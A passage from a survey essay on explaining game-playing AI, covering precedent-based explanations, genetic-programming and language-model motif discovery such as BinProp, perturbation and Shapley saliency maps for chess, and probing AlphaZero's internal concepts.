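In *RePAIR*, Koller, Fürnkranz and Bertram (2026) trained a network on 80,000 games without using any evaluations. They hid many of the positions in each game and had the network reconstruct them from the rest. In plots of the resulting embeddings, positions form groups by stage of the game, by opening, and by the theme of a chess puzzle, such as a checkmate on the back row. The groups are clearer than in plots of the raw boards.

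These groups correspond to ideas that players use, which is promising for explanation. But the plots show only broad tendencies, and Koller and colleagues didn't test whether a position's nearest neighbours would make good precedents. Their training task doesn't directly teach the network to separate two similar positions with opposite results, but they suggest also training it to predict evaluations, which might help.

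An embedding from a separate network gives no information about how an engine chose its move. If the embedding comes from the engine's own network, the engine at least processes the nearest positions in a similar way, though a player may still be unable to see why.

### Cases or patterns

A program can look for a similar case when it needs one, or extract general patterns from cases in advance. Ghalem, Berramla and colleagues survey both approaches in *On the Artificial Reasoning with Chess* (2024). They report that strict matching finds better cases but fewer of them, and that one program with a strict measure of similarity won few games. Patterns apply more widely but can be wrong in the position at hand. One pattern-based program halved the number of positions it had to search but picked the best move only 17% of the time.

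The survey doesn't settle which approach is better, because the programs it covers had different aims, data and hardware. Its most useful proposal for explanation is to keep the cases from which a program derived each pattern. A player who doubts the rule "push the pawn in a race" could then look at the games it came from, and a programmer who found a race where pushing the pawn loses could correct the rule.

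### Examples of how an agent behaves

Programs that learn by trial and error, often called agents, usually have no library of cases. Researchers have found other ways to explain these agents with examples, mostly in video games.

In 2023, Eoin Kenny, Mycal Tucker and Julie Shah built a system that uses examples to make decisions. A person picks a few prototypes, which are typical situations for each action, such as a bend where a car should turn left. The system wraps around an already trained agent, compares the current situation with each prototype, and chooses the action from these similarities. The agents played about as well as before. In a user study, people who saw the prototypes did better at their task and at judging when to trust the agent than people who had a standard explanation method or none. Because the comparison with the prototypes produces the action, it explains the decision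 more faithfully than an example found afterwards. But the network still measures similarity in its own way, so a person may not see why the agent treats a situation as a left-hand bend.

HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir presented in 2018, summarises an agent's behaviour by showing short clips of its most important moments. It measures the importance of a situation s as

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a),

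where Q(s,a) is the agent's estimate of how well things will go after action a. If the best action is worth 900 points and the worst 100, the importance is 800. If all the actions are worth about the same, the moment tells a viewer little. In a study with the video game Ms. Pac-Man, people judged the abilities of different agents more accurately from these clips than from simpler summaries.

The formula would need changing for chess. Nearly every position allows some move that gives away the queen, so the gap between the best and worst moves is almost always large. The gap between the best and second-best moves would be more informative. Such a summary helps people judge an agent as a whole, but it doesn't explain any single decision.

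Matthew Olson and colleagues (2021) generate counterfactual states, which are images from an Atari game changed slightly so that the agent chooses a different action. If removing an enemy on the left makes the agent stop moving right, the enemy was probably part of the reason it moved right. One study tested whether people could tell these images from real ones. In another, people without expertise in machine learning were better at identifying a flawed agent with the generated images than with similar images from real games or with no explanation.

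That result suggests that a small, deliberate change can be more informative than a real precedent, which usually differs from the present situation in several ways. But a generated image may show something that could never happen in the game. In chess, a program can avoid this by moving one piece at a time and checking that the resulting position is legal.

### Does a precedent explain anything?

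A precedent can persuade a player without explaining the move. A player may be impressed that a grandmaster won after the same pawn push, but the opponent may have blundered later for an unrelated reason. A large collection of games, like a large library of XPs, will also contain support for many bad moves. Even with a good precedent, the player must still work out which of the many features the two positions share made the move succeed.

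A contrast case, in which a small change reverses the verdict, helps the player see which features of a position matter. Someone who sees the two pawn races side by side learns at once that the placement of White's pawn decides the result. But they might wrongly conclude that the pawn has to be on a5 to win. More contrasts, each starting from the lost position, can correct this.

| Single change | Result | What it suggests |
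| --- | --- | --- |
| White's pawn from a4 to a5 | White wins | White was one move too slow |
| Black's pawn from h4 to h5 | White wins | The pawns' relative progress matters, not the square a5 |
| White's king from c3 to d3 | White no longer loses | The king had been just too far away to stop Black's pawn |

A player can learn most of what decides the race from these three positions. They don't show that the first queen controls the other pawn's promotion square, so the player also needs to see the line of moves. If an engine's evaluation changes in the same way in all three positions, the contrasts are also evidence of how the engine will behave in similar races. A single precedent doesn't provide that evidence. Nearby positions where a claim fails can be used to test a general pattern in the same way.

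Contrasts are harder to choose in a middlegame. Moving any piece by one square may leave something undefended, so many small changes reverse the verdict for reasons unrelated to the player's question. A program can find all these changes by trying each one, but it needs another way to decide which to show.

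## Patterns discovered by machine

Guid's experts had to work out for themselves what makes a bishop bad, and Kerner's program needed hand-made explanation patterns to start from. A program can instead generate many candidate patterns and keep the ones that pass a test. Nobody then has to know in advance what to look for, but a pattern can pass a poorly chosen test without explaining anything.

### Evolving small programs

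In 2025, Eberhardinger, Rupp and colleagues tried discovering patterns by machine for Tic-Tac-Toe in *Towards Cognitive-Plausible Explanations for Board Game Agents with Genetic Programming*. Their patterns are feature programs, short pieces of code that check what is on one or more squares. They had a minimax program play 100 games against an opponent that moved at random, and recorded 319 of the minimax program's decisions.

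Genetic programming, a kind of artificial evolution, then produced the patterns. It started with 200 random feature programs and repeatedly changed parts of the better ones or combined two of them. A feature program counted as better if its check was true in more of the recorded positions. Every 50 generations, the process added the best one to a store, which held 1,000 programs after 50,000 generations.

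The last step was to learn a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a move. Only 21 of the 1,000 feature programs helped the tree predict the minimax program's chosen move, so Eberhardinger and colleagues discarded the rest. On one path, the tree checks that the player holds the top two squares of the left column and that the bottom one is empty, and then plays there. A person would say that the move completes the column, but nothing in the tree represents completing a column. One question on this path is whether the middle square is empty if the opponent holds the bottom one, and otherwise whether the bottom one is empty.

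The odd questions come partly from the test. A feature program that compares a square with itself always returns true, so it gets the highest possible rating even though it gives no information about the move. The decision tree removes such programs later, but by then the search has spent much of its effort on common patterns rather than important ones.

Eberhardinger and colleagues found the tree their method produced for Connect 4 incomprehensible. The method kept 379 feature programs from 439 recorded decisions, and many of the programs looked at only one or two squares. With almost as many patterns as decisions, the tree may have been treating many positions as special cases. The researchers don't report how often their trees choose the minimax program's move in either game, so the behavioural faithfulness of even the readable Tic-Tac-Toe explanations is unknown. A tree could reproduce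 all 319 Tic-Tac-Toe decisions and still choose a different move from the minimax program in a new position.

*Extracting tactics learned from self-play in general games* (Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that extracted patterns in 43 games. The program starts with simple patterns around a move, such as a white stone on the next square, and combines them into larger ones while it plays against itself. It can produce several hundred patterns, each with its own weight. Soemers and colleagues then trained small decision trees to imitate the full set. A tree five questions deep uses at most 31 patterns.

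The trees were evaluated on how well they play, not how often they agree with the original program. In 30 of the larger games, a Monte Carlo tree search guided by one type of tree, three questions deep, scored 70% on average against an unguided search. The same search scored 58% when guided by the full set of patterns, probably because checking hundreds of patterns takes time away from the search.

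A pattern that helps a program isn't always good advice for a person. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. One tree learned to play between two enemy stones that might later link up, an idea similar to one Hex players know well. It gives such moves a 22% chance of being best, against 1% for other moves. Another tree begins with a pattern that strongly discourages certain moves. Soemers and colleagues know of no tactical reason for this pattern and suspect that it comes from weak play during training. A beginner who learned from that tree couldn't tell that the advice was bad.

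### Motifs from a language model

Randomly changing code is a slow way to find an idea like the passed pawn. A language model can immediately write a function that checks for one, because the idea is common in its training text. In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025), a language model writes Python functions as features for a decision tree that predicts a chess position's evaluation. The prompt contains positions from one part of the tree, their evaluations, and a request for ten functions that help separate the strong positions from the weak ones.

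*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) uses language models to explain why an engine prefers one move to another. Its method, BinProp (short for "binary properties"), first builds a library of motifs. Each motif is a Python function that returns True if a position has a particular feature and False otherwise.

The library comes from 200,000 positions in strong players' Lichess games, each evaluated by Stockfish 18. The player to move is ahead by 125 to 250 centipawns in half of them and behind by the same margin in the rest. Press and Golubev call these the winning and losing sets, though by Lichess's formula the player to move in a "winning" position has only about a 61% to 72% chance of winning.

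The language model proposes one motif at a time, for 100 steps. For each motif f, BinProp calculates the separation

Δ(f) = P(f is true | winning) − P(f is true | losing).

The motif "the player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of winning positions and 5.5% of losing ones, so its separation is 56 percentage points. A motif is added to the library only if its separation is more than one point.

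A new motif also has to differ from the existing ones. BinProp checks how many of the winning positions where the new motif is true also have an existing motif. If more than 70% do, BinProp keeps only the motif with the larger separation. For example, one candidate was true when the player had an advantage in pieces after allowing for pawns. In all 10,870 winning positions where it was true, the player was also ahead in material. Its separation was only 9.7 points, so BinProp rejected it.

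Eight language models produced 192 motifs in this way, with each model producing between 11 and 44. Many are standard ideas, such as having both bishops when the opponent doesn't. Others are ideas a player might recognise but would never count. For example, one of Opus 5's motifs is true when the share of legal moves that risk losing the moved piece is at least 12 percentage points higher for the opponent than for the player.

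### Choosing motifs for one move

To explain a move, BinProp uses Stockfish to continue the game from that move and from a weaker alternative. It collects quiet positions from several lines after each. Positions after the better move that keep its advantage are positives, and positions after the weaker move are negatives. The fit of a motif is the share of positives where it is true or the share of negatives where it is false, whichever is lower. BinProp ranks the motifs by

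Δ(f) × fit(f)

and uses the top three.

This formula favours general motifs over specific ones. In Opus 5's library, the motif for material advantage has a separation of 48.4 points, and the motif for an opponent's bad bishop or knight has a separation of 8.0. Suppose the material motif has a fit of 50% and the bad-piece motif fits perfectly. Their scores are 0.242 and 0.080, so BinProp ranks material first, although the bad piece describes the difference between the two moves much better. In the experiments, a motif normally needs a fit of at least 50% to count, so fit can at most double a motif's score, while separation varies from about 1 to 56 points.

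A language model then turns the chosen motifs into sentences, starting from facts the code has found on the board, such as which squares a bishop attacks.

### Nearby negatives

Two sets of positions can differ in many ways that have nothing to do with which side is better. In one of Press and Golubev's examples, the best move is a capture on d4 and the alternative is a queen capture on b5. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" is true in the positions after the first move and false in those after the second. It separates the two sets perfectly but doesn't explain why White's position is better. Press and Golubev call such motifs brittle.

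They detect them with nearby negatives, which are positions that also follow the best move, but in which the player with the advantage later makes a weaker move and loses that advantage. A nearby negative shares its whole history with a good position except for the last two plies, so the boards look very similar. As with moving a single pawn in the pawn race, little changes except the verdict, but here the position always comes from legal play.

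For each of 100 positions from master games, the language model gets four positives and four negatives. The test then uses 24 other positions (eight positives, eight negatives and eight nearby negatives). A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups. If "Black has a pawn on d6" correctly classifies all the positives and negatives but is also true of every nearby negative, its accuracies are 100%, 100% and 0%, so it scores zero, whereas averaging them would give 67%.

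This test catches bad explanations that look convincing on a few examples. When asked directly for an explanation, Fable 5 proposed the motif that White's queen is on d1 and Black's is on a5. One of Opus 5's motifs was that each side has a queen and at least one rook. Both motifs fitted the boards in the prompt but scored zero.

The test can also give zero to a good explanation. Suppose the best move wins a pawn, and White later wastes the advantage with a careless rook move. White is still a pawn ahead, so "White is ahead in material" is also true in the nearby negative. This will happen often, because the last two plies of a nearby negative never include a capture. A coach would be right to say that the first move is good because it wins a pawn, but the test counts only motifs that also disappear when White loses the advantage for some other reason.

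### The scores

Press and Golubev compared BinProp with direct prompting, in which the same language model sees only the eight example boards and then proposes three motifs for each position. They repeated the experiment in Go, draughts (American checkers) and shogi, with a different engine for each game. The table gives average scores in percent, first for direct prompting and then BinProp.

| Language model | Chess | Go | Draughts | Shogi |
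| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | 3.1 → 29.6 | 15.9 → 31.4 | 35.5 → 24.1 | 26.9 → 32.7 |
| Opus 5 | 4.9 → 29.1 | 19.0 → 30.1 | 42.5 → 48.3 | 30.0 → 32.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5 → 25.4 | 18.1 → 30.3 | 37.1 → 49.7 | 29.7 → 31.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1 → 23.3 | 14.1 → 29.9 | 35.9 → 50.6 | 23.1 → 33.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.9 → 21.6 | 14.1 → 27.4 | 41.5 → 52.8 | 25.3 → 32.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3 → 21.4 | 5.1 → 14.9 | 13.0 → 35.2 | 8.6 → 29.3 |
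| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2 → 20.5 | 24.5 → 30.0 | 39.3 → 50.2 | 27.5 → 32.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 10.2 → 17.4 | 10.9 → 26.4 | 37.8 → 40.1 | 20.4 → 23.3 |

BinProp improved 31 of the 32 results. The exception is Fable 5's score in draughts, which fell by 11 points. In chess, the gains are large for most models, though DeepSeek's is small enough that it could be due to chance. The gains in shogi are mostly modest because direct prompting already did fairly well there.

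The scores are low and hard to interpret. A function that guessed at random for each position would get about four of the eight right on average in each group, but the worst of its three groups would average only about 2.8, for a score of 35%. No average for chess, Go or shogi in the table is that high. The motifs may still contain more information than random guesses. Random guesses are wrong independently of one another, while a real motif tends to give the same answer on similar boards, so it often gets a whole group wrong and scores zero. Still, a score of 30% can't be read as "right 30% of the time", and the comparison between methods is more informative than the scores alone.

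Press and Golubev also looked for the source of the improvement. For four of the language models, they replaced the ranking formula with a random choice among the motifs that fit the example boards, and the scores hardly changed. When they ranked motifs by separation without checking for fit, Qwen3.5's score fell to 1.6%. The formula therefore adds little, but checking each motif against the current position is essential.

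The benefit of feedback is less clear. During the search, the language model gets feedback on which proposals failed, with examples of positions where they went wrong. In shorter runs, Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 did better when they proposed each motif without this feedback, while GLM-5.2 did worse. Each comparison used a single run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Other methods can do badly on this test because they have a different purpose. Cui and colleagues' written strategies, which players use to choose moves, scored 2.4% when Press and Golubev adapted them. A plan for answering the opponent's replies may help a player even if it contains no feature that separates good positions from bad ones.

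### Go and move 37

In Go, direct prompting again produced motifs about particular places on the board, such as three black stones on one fixed segment, while BinProp's motifs describe things that can occur anywhere. GPT-5.6 Sol found one that compares how many stones each side has in groups with only one or two liberties, which are the empty points next to a group. A group with no liberties left comes off the board, so the motif roughly measures which side has more stones in danger.

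Press and Golubev also applied the library to AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol. They compared it with the three best alternatives according to KataGo, a modern Go program, and found three motifs that are true eight plies after move 37 but not after the alternatives. Their explanation is more systematic than the commentators', but it was still made without AlphaGo, and motifs found from only a few lines of play could easily be brittle.

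### Do better motifs mean better explanations?

If motifs with higher scores contain more chess knowledge, they should also be better at evaluating positions. To test this, Press and Golubev drew many sets of ten motifs and made each set into a simple evaluation function, a weighted sum much like Stockfish's old one but with yes-or-no terms. They checked how often each function rated the continuation of Stockfish's best move above that of a weaker move. Sets with higher average scores agreed with Stockfish more often, with a correlation of 0.66. This is decent evidence that the score measures something real about chess, but it isn't fully independent, because Stockfish also determined which positions counted as positive and negative.

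Fifteen titled players, most of them FIDE Masters (the title below International Master), then compared the explanations. Each question showed two positions and two explanations from the same language model, one produced with BinProp and the other by direct prompting. The players chose the explanation that better showed why one position was stronger, without knowing which method had produced each.

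| Questions | Choices | Preferred BinProp | Preferred the higher-scoring explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 232 | 59.9% (48.5 to 70.9) | 60.8% (49.8 to 71.5) |
| At least 75% agreement | 133 | 66.9% (49.6 to 82.8) | 68.4% (51.4 to 84.0) |
| Unanimous | 71 | 74.6% (48.4 to 94.7) | 77.5% (52.9 to 95.2) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Every interval for BinProp includes 50%, so masters may have no preference between the methods. The evidence for the score is slightly better. Thirteen of the fifteen players chose the higher-scoring explanation more often, while ten chose BinProp more often. Two masters who answered the same question agreed only 63% of the time, which suggests that many pairs of explanations were close or that masters want different things from an explanation.

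Fable 5's gain of 26 points on the automatic test therefore does not indicate how much people will prefer the result. The study measured preference but did not test whether the players could find better moves or predict Stockfish after reading the explanations.

### Motifs that are hard to read

Some of the motifs would make poor lessons. One of Fable 5's, named "Parity bind: bad enemy bishop, pawn clamp, or queenless outside majority", is three motifs joined by "or", with several further conditions attached. Nineteen of Fable 5's 20 motifs combine several ideas, as do 37 of GPT-5.5's 44. Opus 5 scored almost as well as Fable 5 with a much more readable library, in which 20 of the 30 motifs concern a single idea.

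Combining ideas can raise a motif's score without improving the explanation. BinProp tests the whole function, but the player reads only about the part that made it true on the given board. Suppose a motif is true in four of eight positives because of a passed pawn and in the other four because of an attack on the king. The motif scores 100% on the positives, but a player who reads only about the passed pawn gets a reason that applies to half of them. Press and Golubev calculate their score from the code before anyone writes the sentences, so it can't reflect this difference.

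### What the motifs explain

BinProp uses only Stockfish's moves and evaluations, so it would give the same explanations for any engine that produced the same moves and evaluations. Press and Golubev don't claim to reproduce the engine's reasoning. But a motif that passes the test fits Stockfish's evaluations in related positions, which is evidence of behavioural faithfulness that Kerner's comments couldn't provide.

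BinProp also shares a weakness with the Ljubljana tutor. It compares quiet positions 8 to 26 plies after the start, and by then the cause of an advantage may have disappeared from the board, as it had in the example of the careless pawn push.

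## Marking the pieces that matter

A saliency map is a picture of the current position in which colours mark the squares or pieces that most affect a program's output. The usual way to make one is perturbation, which involves removing one piece, running the program again, recording how much its output changes, and putting the piece back before removing the next. This method needs only the program's output, so it works for both Stockfish and a neural network.

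### Which change to record

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) discusses a position in which Stockfish moves a white bishop to b6, where it attacks Black's queen on c7 and rook on a5. A white knight on a4 protects the bishop. White's queen, on d1, plays no part in this, but removing it changes every evaluation a great deal, and two earlier methods, by Greydanus and colleagues and by Iyer and colleagues, mark the queen as important.

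A black pawn on c6 causes a different error. Removing it makes another move, Bb4, more attractive but leaves Bb6 as good as before. A map that records any change in how the program rates moves will mark the pawn, even though the pawn doesn't help to explain Bb6.

Puri and colleagues' method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), looks for pieces whose removal hurts the chosen move in particular and leaves the ranking of the other moves alone. Let Q(s,a) be the program's value for move a in position s, â the move it chose, and s′ the position without the piece. SARFA first turns the values into shares that add up to 1, and measures how much of its share the chosen move loses:

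P(s,â) = exp Q(s,â) / Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

Δp = P(s,â) − P(s′,â)

It then calculates the shares of the other moves among themselves, before and after the removal. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The piece's score is

K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

S is the harmonic mean of K and Δp. It stays close to the smaller of the two, so a piece scores high only when both are high.

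Suppose White has 31 moves, the chosen one is worth 5 and the rest are worth 0.

| Piece removed | Effect on the values | Δp | K | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queen | Every move loses 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight | The chosen move drops to 0 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Pawn | One other move rises to 5 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

The queen disappears from the map, as it should. The pawn only fades: with K at 1 it would have scored 0.55.

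The scores also depend on how much better the chosen move is than the others. If that move were only 0.25 better than each of the other 30, its share would start at 0.04, and no piece could score above 0.08. SARFA therefore suits puzzles, where one move is far better than the rest. In a quiet opening position like the one with 1…c5, the whole map would be faint, and brightening it would also brighten the noise.

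### Forty players and fifteen puzzles

Puri and colleagues gave forty players, rated between 1600 and 2000, fifteen puzzles at about their level. Each puzzle had either no marks or a map from one of three methods.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.8% | 71.0 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.6% | 102.3 seconds |

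Players solved more puzzles, and solved them faster, with SARFA's maps. The other maps hurt their performance. Puri and colleagues observed that Greydanus and colleagues' maps often confused players by marking pieces unrelated to the tactic. The last row is harder to trust, because the paper's text describes the maps in that row as marginally better than none, but by its own figures they were by far the worst. The paper also gives no margins of error.

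Even if the gain is real, it came from giving players a hint. Stockfish had already found the winning move when SARFA made the map, so the marks showed players which pieces were in the solution. A coach who pointed to the same pieces would probably have helped about as much. The study didn't test whether players could explain why the move worked, or whether they did better on later puzzles without marks.

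A second test compared the maps with expert opinion. Three players rated above 2200 marked the pieces that mattered for the correct move in 100 puzzles, with disagreements settled by majority vote. SARFA scored 0.92 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every important piece gets a higher score than every unimportant one. The score stayed at 0.92 after the researchers removed a random unimportant piece from each position, so the maps don't seem to depend on irrelevant details. This is good evidence that SARFA's marks are accurate about the position, but weaker evidence about how Stockfish chose the move, since the experts were judging the move and knew nothing about the search.

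### Dividing the evaluation among the pieces

SARFA removes one piece at a time, so it can miss the combined effects of pieces. In *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, Spinnato (2025) removes pieces in combinations. He then divides White's winning chance among the pieces using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the people who earned it. He calculates the winning chance from Stockfish's centipawn score with the Lichess formula.

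The calculation starts from a board with only the two kings, which is a draw and counts as 50%. It then adds the other pieces one by one, in every possible order, and averages how much each piece changes White's chance when it arrives:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)].

Here n is the number of pieces apart from the kings, the sum runs over every set S of pieces without piece i, and f(S) is White's chance with only the kings and the pieces in S on the board. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the pieces in S arrive before i.

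In Spinnato's first example, White has two rooks against a queen, and the engine gives each side a 50% chance. Each rook has a Shapley value of +28 points and the queen has −56, which add up to the evaluation (50 + 28 + 28 − 56 = 50). But losing the rook on e3 lowers White's chance by 22 points, not 28. If the queen is already gone, losing that rook lowers it by less than 2 points, because White still wins with the other rook. A Shapley value is an average over boards like these, most of which the player will never see, and Spinnato warns against reading it as the effect of removing the piece.

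The averaging can also hide the reason an attack works. Suppose an attack is worth 0 with neither of two pieces, 1 with either alone and 5 with both. Each piece contributes 1 if it is added first and 4 if it is added second, so each gets an average of 2.5. Two other pairs would get the same values.

| Pair of pieces | Neither | Either alone | Both | Loss if one goes | Shapley value of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
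| They attack together | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| They work separately | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Either can do the whole job | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |

A player in the first situation must keep both pieces near the king, while a player in the last can safely trade one off. The Shapley values don't distinguish these situations. Removing one piece at a time does distinguish them, but in the last row it gives both pieces a value of zero, which wrongly suggests that White could do without both. A program could report the cooperation directly, as the value of both pieces together minus the value of each alone (5 − 1 − 1 = 3 for the attack). But with 14 pieces it would have 91 pairs to report, and the player would still have to find out what each pair does.

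Some of Spinnato's maps do give a player a good start. In one puzzle, White has a king on g7, a queen on c7 and a bishop on f3, and Black has a king on a8, a queen on b7 and a rook on a7. Black's queen gets a smaller value than Black's rook, which is odd enough to make a player look again. The bishop pins Black's queen, because the bishop would attack the king if the queen left the diagonal. Black's queen pins White's queen in the same way. The solution is 1.Kh8, which frees White's queen to give mate on c8. The map draws attention to the pins, but it can't mark the king as the piece that has to move, because Spinnato never removes a king and so never gives it a value.

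### Positions that could not occur

Engines don't evaluate positions without a king, and removing other pieces can also make a position illegal. If the removed piece was blocking a check, one side may be giving check on its own turn. Spinnato then gives the move to the other side, and if the position is still illegal, he counts it as a draw. These fixes let the calculation continue, but they can change the evaluation. When two kings stand in opposition, for example, whose turn it is can determine whether the game is a win or a draw.

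Legal positions can mislead as well. In another of Spinnato's examples, a white pawn on f4 gets a negative value because it blocks White's rook, and without the pawn White would be checkmating Black. This is useful to know, but White may have no way to get rid of the pawn.

The number of boards doubles with every piece. Fourteen pieces give 16,384 combinations, which Spinnato treats as about the practical limit, and the 30 pieces at the start of a game give more than a billion. He therefore samples at most 10,000 boards and gives Stockfish a tenth of a second for each, compared with five seconds for the real position. If Stockfish needs the full five seconds to find a tactic, the map reflects the evaluations of a weaker version of Stockfish.

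Several researchers have adapted saliency maps to chess, including Fritz and Fürnkranz (2021) in *Some Chess-Specific Improvements for Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps*. *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations* presents a method that moves pieces to other squares as well as removing them, so it can give the king a score. On 102 puzzles, the method did about as well as the best existing techniques. *PVCFA* follows the pieces along a whole line of play, because a piece may not matter until three moves later. That should catch more of the plan, but it may also mark more pieces, and players in the puzzle study did badly with crowded maps.

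Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, reject perturbation for chess because nobody can say which altered boards are "close" to the original. They instead control what information from the board reaches the network, and claim that this method highlights all the information the network uses and nothing else. If they are right, the case for process faithfulness is stronger for their maps than for any made by removing pieces. But the maps would still not explain what the network does with that information.

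### Tests in Breakthrough

Pálsson and Björnsson tested whether the pieces marked by saliency maps affect who wins, whereas most checks assess whether the marks look sensible. They trained an AlphaZero-like program to play Breakthrough on a small board and applied seven saliency methods to its evaluations. In 10,000 positions, they removed either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked piece of the player to move, then let the program play both sides to the end. These are the results for four of the methods in level positions, where the player to move won 51% of games when no piece was removed.

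| Method | Wins without the top piece | Wins without the bottom piece |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion (remove one piece at a time) | 31% | 46% |
| LIME (fit a simple sum to many altered boards) | 34% | 55% |
| Shapley values, estimated by sampling | 38% | 58% |
| Gradient (sensitivity to tiny changes in the input) | 49% | 52% |

The gradient method barely found the important pieces. Occlusion did best in the first column, but it had an advantage there because it ranks pieces by how much their removal changes the evaluation. It was worse at finding pieces the player could spare. The player did five points worse without the piece occlusion ranked lowest, but better without the piece LIME or the Shapley values ranked lowest. Pálsson suggests that a spare piece can later leave a player with only harmful moves.

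Another test looked at how the methods scored the piece that went on to win the game by reaching the far side. Four plies before the win, LIME and Shapley values usually gave that piece a high score, while occlusion usually gave it a low one. Both of the better methods change several pieces at once, which is probably why they detect more of the pieces' combined effects.

Pálsson and Björnsson also trained a second model to predict the scores from simple facts about each piece. For the three methods they show, the most important fact was how far the piece had advanced. A player could learn that advanced pieces matter in Breakthrough without looking at any maps.

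### Causal stories about Atari agents

People usually read more into a saliency map than which parts of the picture are bright. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims that researchers had based on saliency maps of game-playing agents, mostly in video games. In every claim, the researchers took the bright area to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also used it to explain the agent's behaviour. They gave further experimental evidence for only three.

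Atrey and colleagues then tested three such stories by changing the state of the game itself. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a gap in the wall lets the ball through to the top layers. Agents have a reputation for aiming at these gaps, and one agent's map was bright there. If the agent had learned to aim at gaps, the brightness should have followed the gap when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. Instead, the brightness faded when the gap moved left and grew when the gap moved right.

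In saliency maps of Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score to find its way. The researchers froze the score, reset it, ran it backwards or replaced it with random numbers. These changes made the agent play worse, by different amounts, but hardly changed the maps. Enemies also seemed to get brighter as they came closer to the player, but measurements showed almost no connection between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies made almost no difference to how bright they were.

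The three cases don't count equally against the maps. The Amidar map highlighted the score, which the agent did depend on, but nobody could have learned from the map how the agent used it. Atrey and colleagues conclude that maps are good for finding hypotheses but can't confirm them. However, people may not notice that anything is missing. Pálsson describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people used saliency maps to judge which concepts mattered to a network. They were right 52% of the time but felt very confident.

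There is a decent case for marking chessboards. Blurring part of a video game's screen can produce an image the game would never show, but removing a chess piece changes the game itself, much as Atrey and colleagues recommend. Pálsson makes a similar point by comparing boards with photographs. A cat with its head removed from the picture is still a cat with a missing head, while a board with one piece removed is usually just another position. SARFA's maps also match strong players' judgments, and they helped people solve puzzles.

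I think this reply answers the objection to blurred images but not the one about stories. Removing a knight can show that a move depends on the knight, but not which of the knight's functions it depends on.

### From a mark to a reason

In one of Puri and colleagues' examples, Stockfish gives up its queen on h7, and the map marks the queen, a rook and a bishop. The researchers' commentary explains that Black's king must take the queen, the rook then gives checkmate on h5, and the bishop stops the king from escaping to g6. But the map does not show these reasons, and the same three marks would also fit an explanation in which the bishop matters because it attacks some other square.

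To choose between the explanations, a program could move the bishop to a different square from which it still guards g6, and then to one from which it doesn't. If Stockfish gives up the queen only in the first case, that supports the explanation about g6. The marks help by reducing the number of pieces to try.

Puri and colleagues concede that a method that removes pieces can't mark an empty square, although an open column or a free square may decide a game. In the pawn race, White loses when White's pawn starts on a4. If a win for White counts as 1 and a loss as 0, White's pawn then gets a Shapley value of +0.25 and Black's gets −0.75. When White's pawn starts on a5, White wins, and the values become +0.75 and −0.25. The values change because the result changes, but neither map marks the reason for the result, which is the empty diagonal from a8 to h1 that the first new queen controls.

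## Concepts inside neural networks and teaching them to grandmasters

A saliency map can't mark the empty diagonal that decides the pawn race, but a neural network that evaluates the race correctly may still represent the diagonal internally. Each layer of a network turns a position into a list of numbers, called its activity, and passes the list to the next layer. Researchers have searched this activity for ideas that players already have, such as king safety, and more recently for ideas that players might lack.

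### Reading a concept with a probe

The standard tool is a probe, a very simple model that estimates from a layer's activity whether a concept is present. For a yes-or-no concept, it calculates

g(z) = σ(w · z + b),

where z is the activity, w gives each number in it a weight, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. To probe for the bishop pair, a researcher runs many positions through the network, labels each one by whether the player to move has both bishops, and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels. The network itself doesn't change. If the probe also gets new positions right, the layer contains the concept in a form that a simple model can read.

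A probe's high score is weak evidence on its own that the network has learned a concept, because the input already contains every fact about the board, and a simple sum can count the pawns without any network. The network can only rearrange this information to make it easier to use. The probe therefore has to score higher on the trained network's activity than on either the raw board or the same network's activity before training.

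In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used positions from human games to probe the network for the terms of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation and for 116 concepts they had programmed themselves. They probed each of the network's 20 blocks of layers at many points in a million steps of training. For many concepts, the probes did badly until about step 32,000. After that, accuracy rose quickly through the first half of the network and then levelled off. AlphaZero was not trained on human games or rewarded for using human ideas, so it apparently learned many of them by playing itself.

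The levelling off suggests that the later blocks do something else, perhaps choosing a move or computing features that were not on the list. McGrath and colleagues also extracted patterns from the network's activity without naming any in advance, and couldn't explain most of those they found in later layers.

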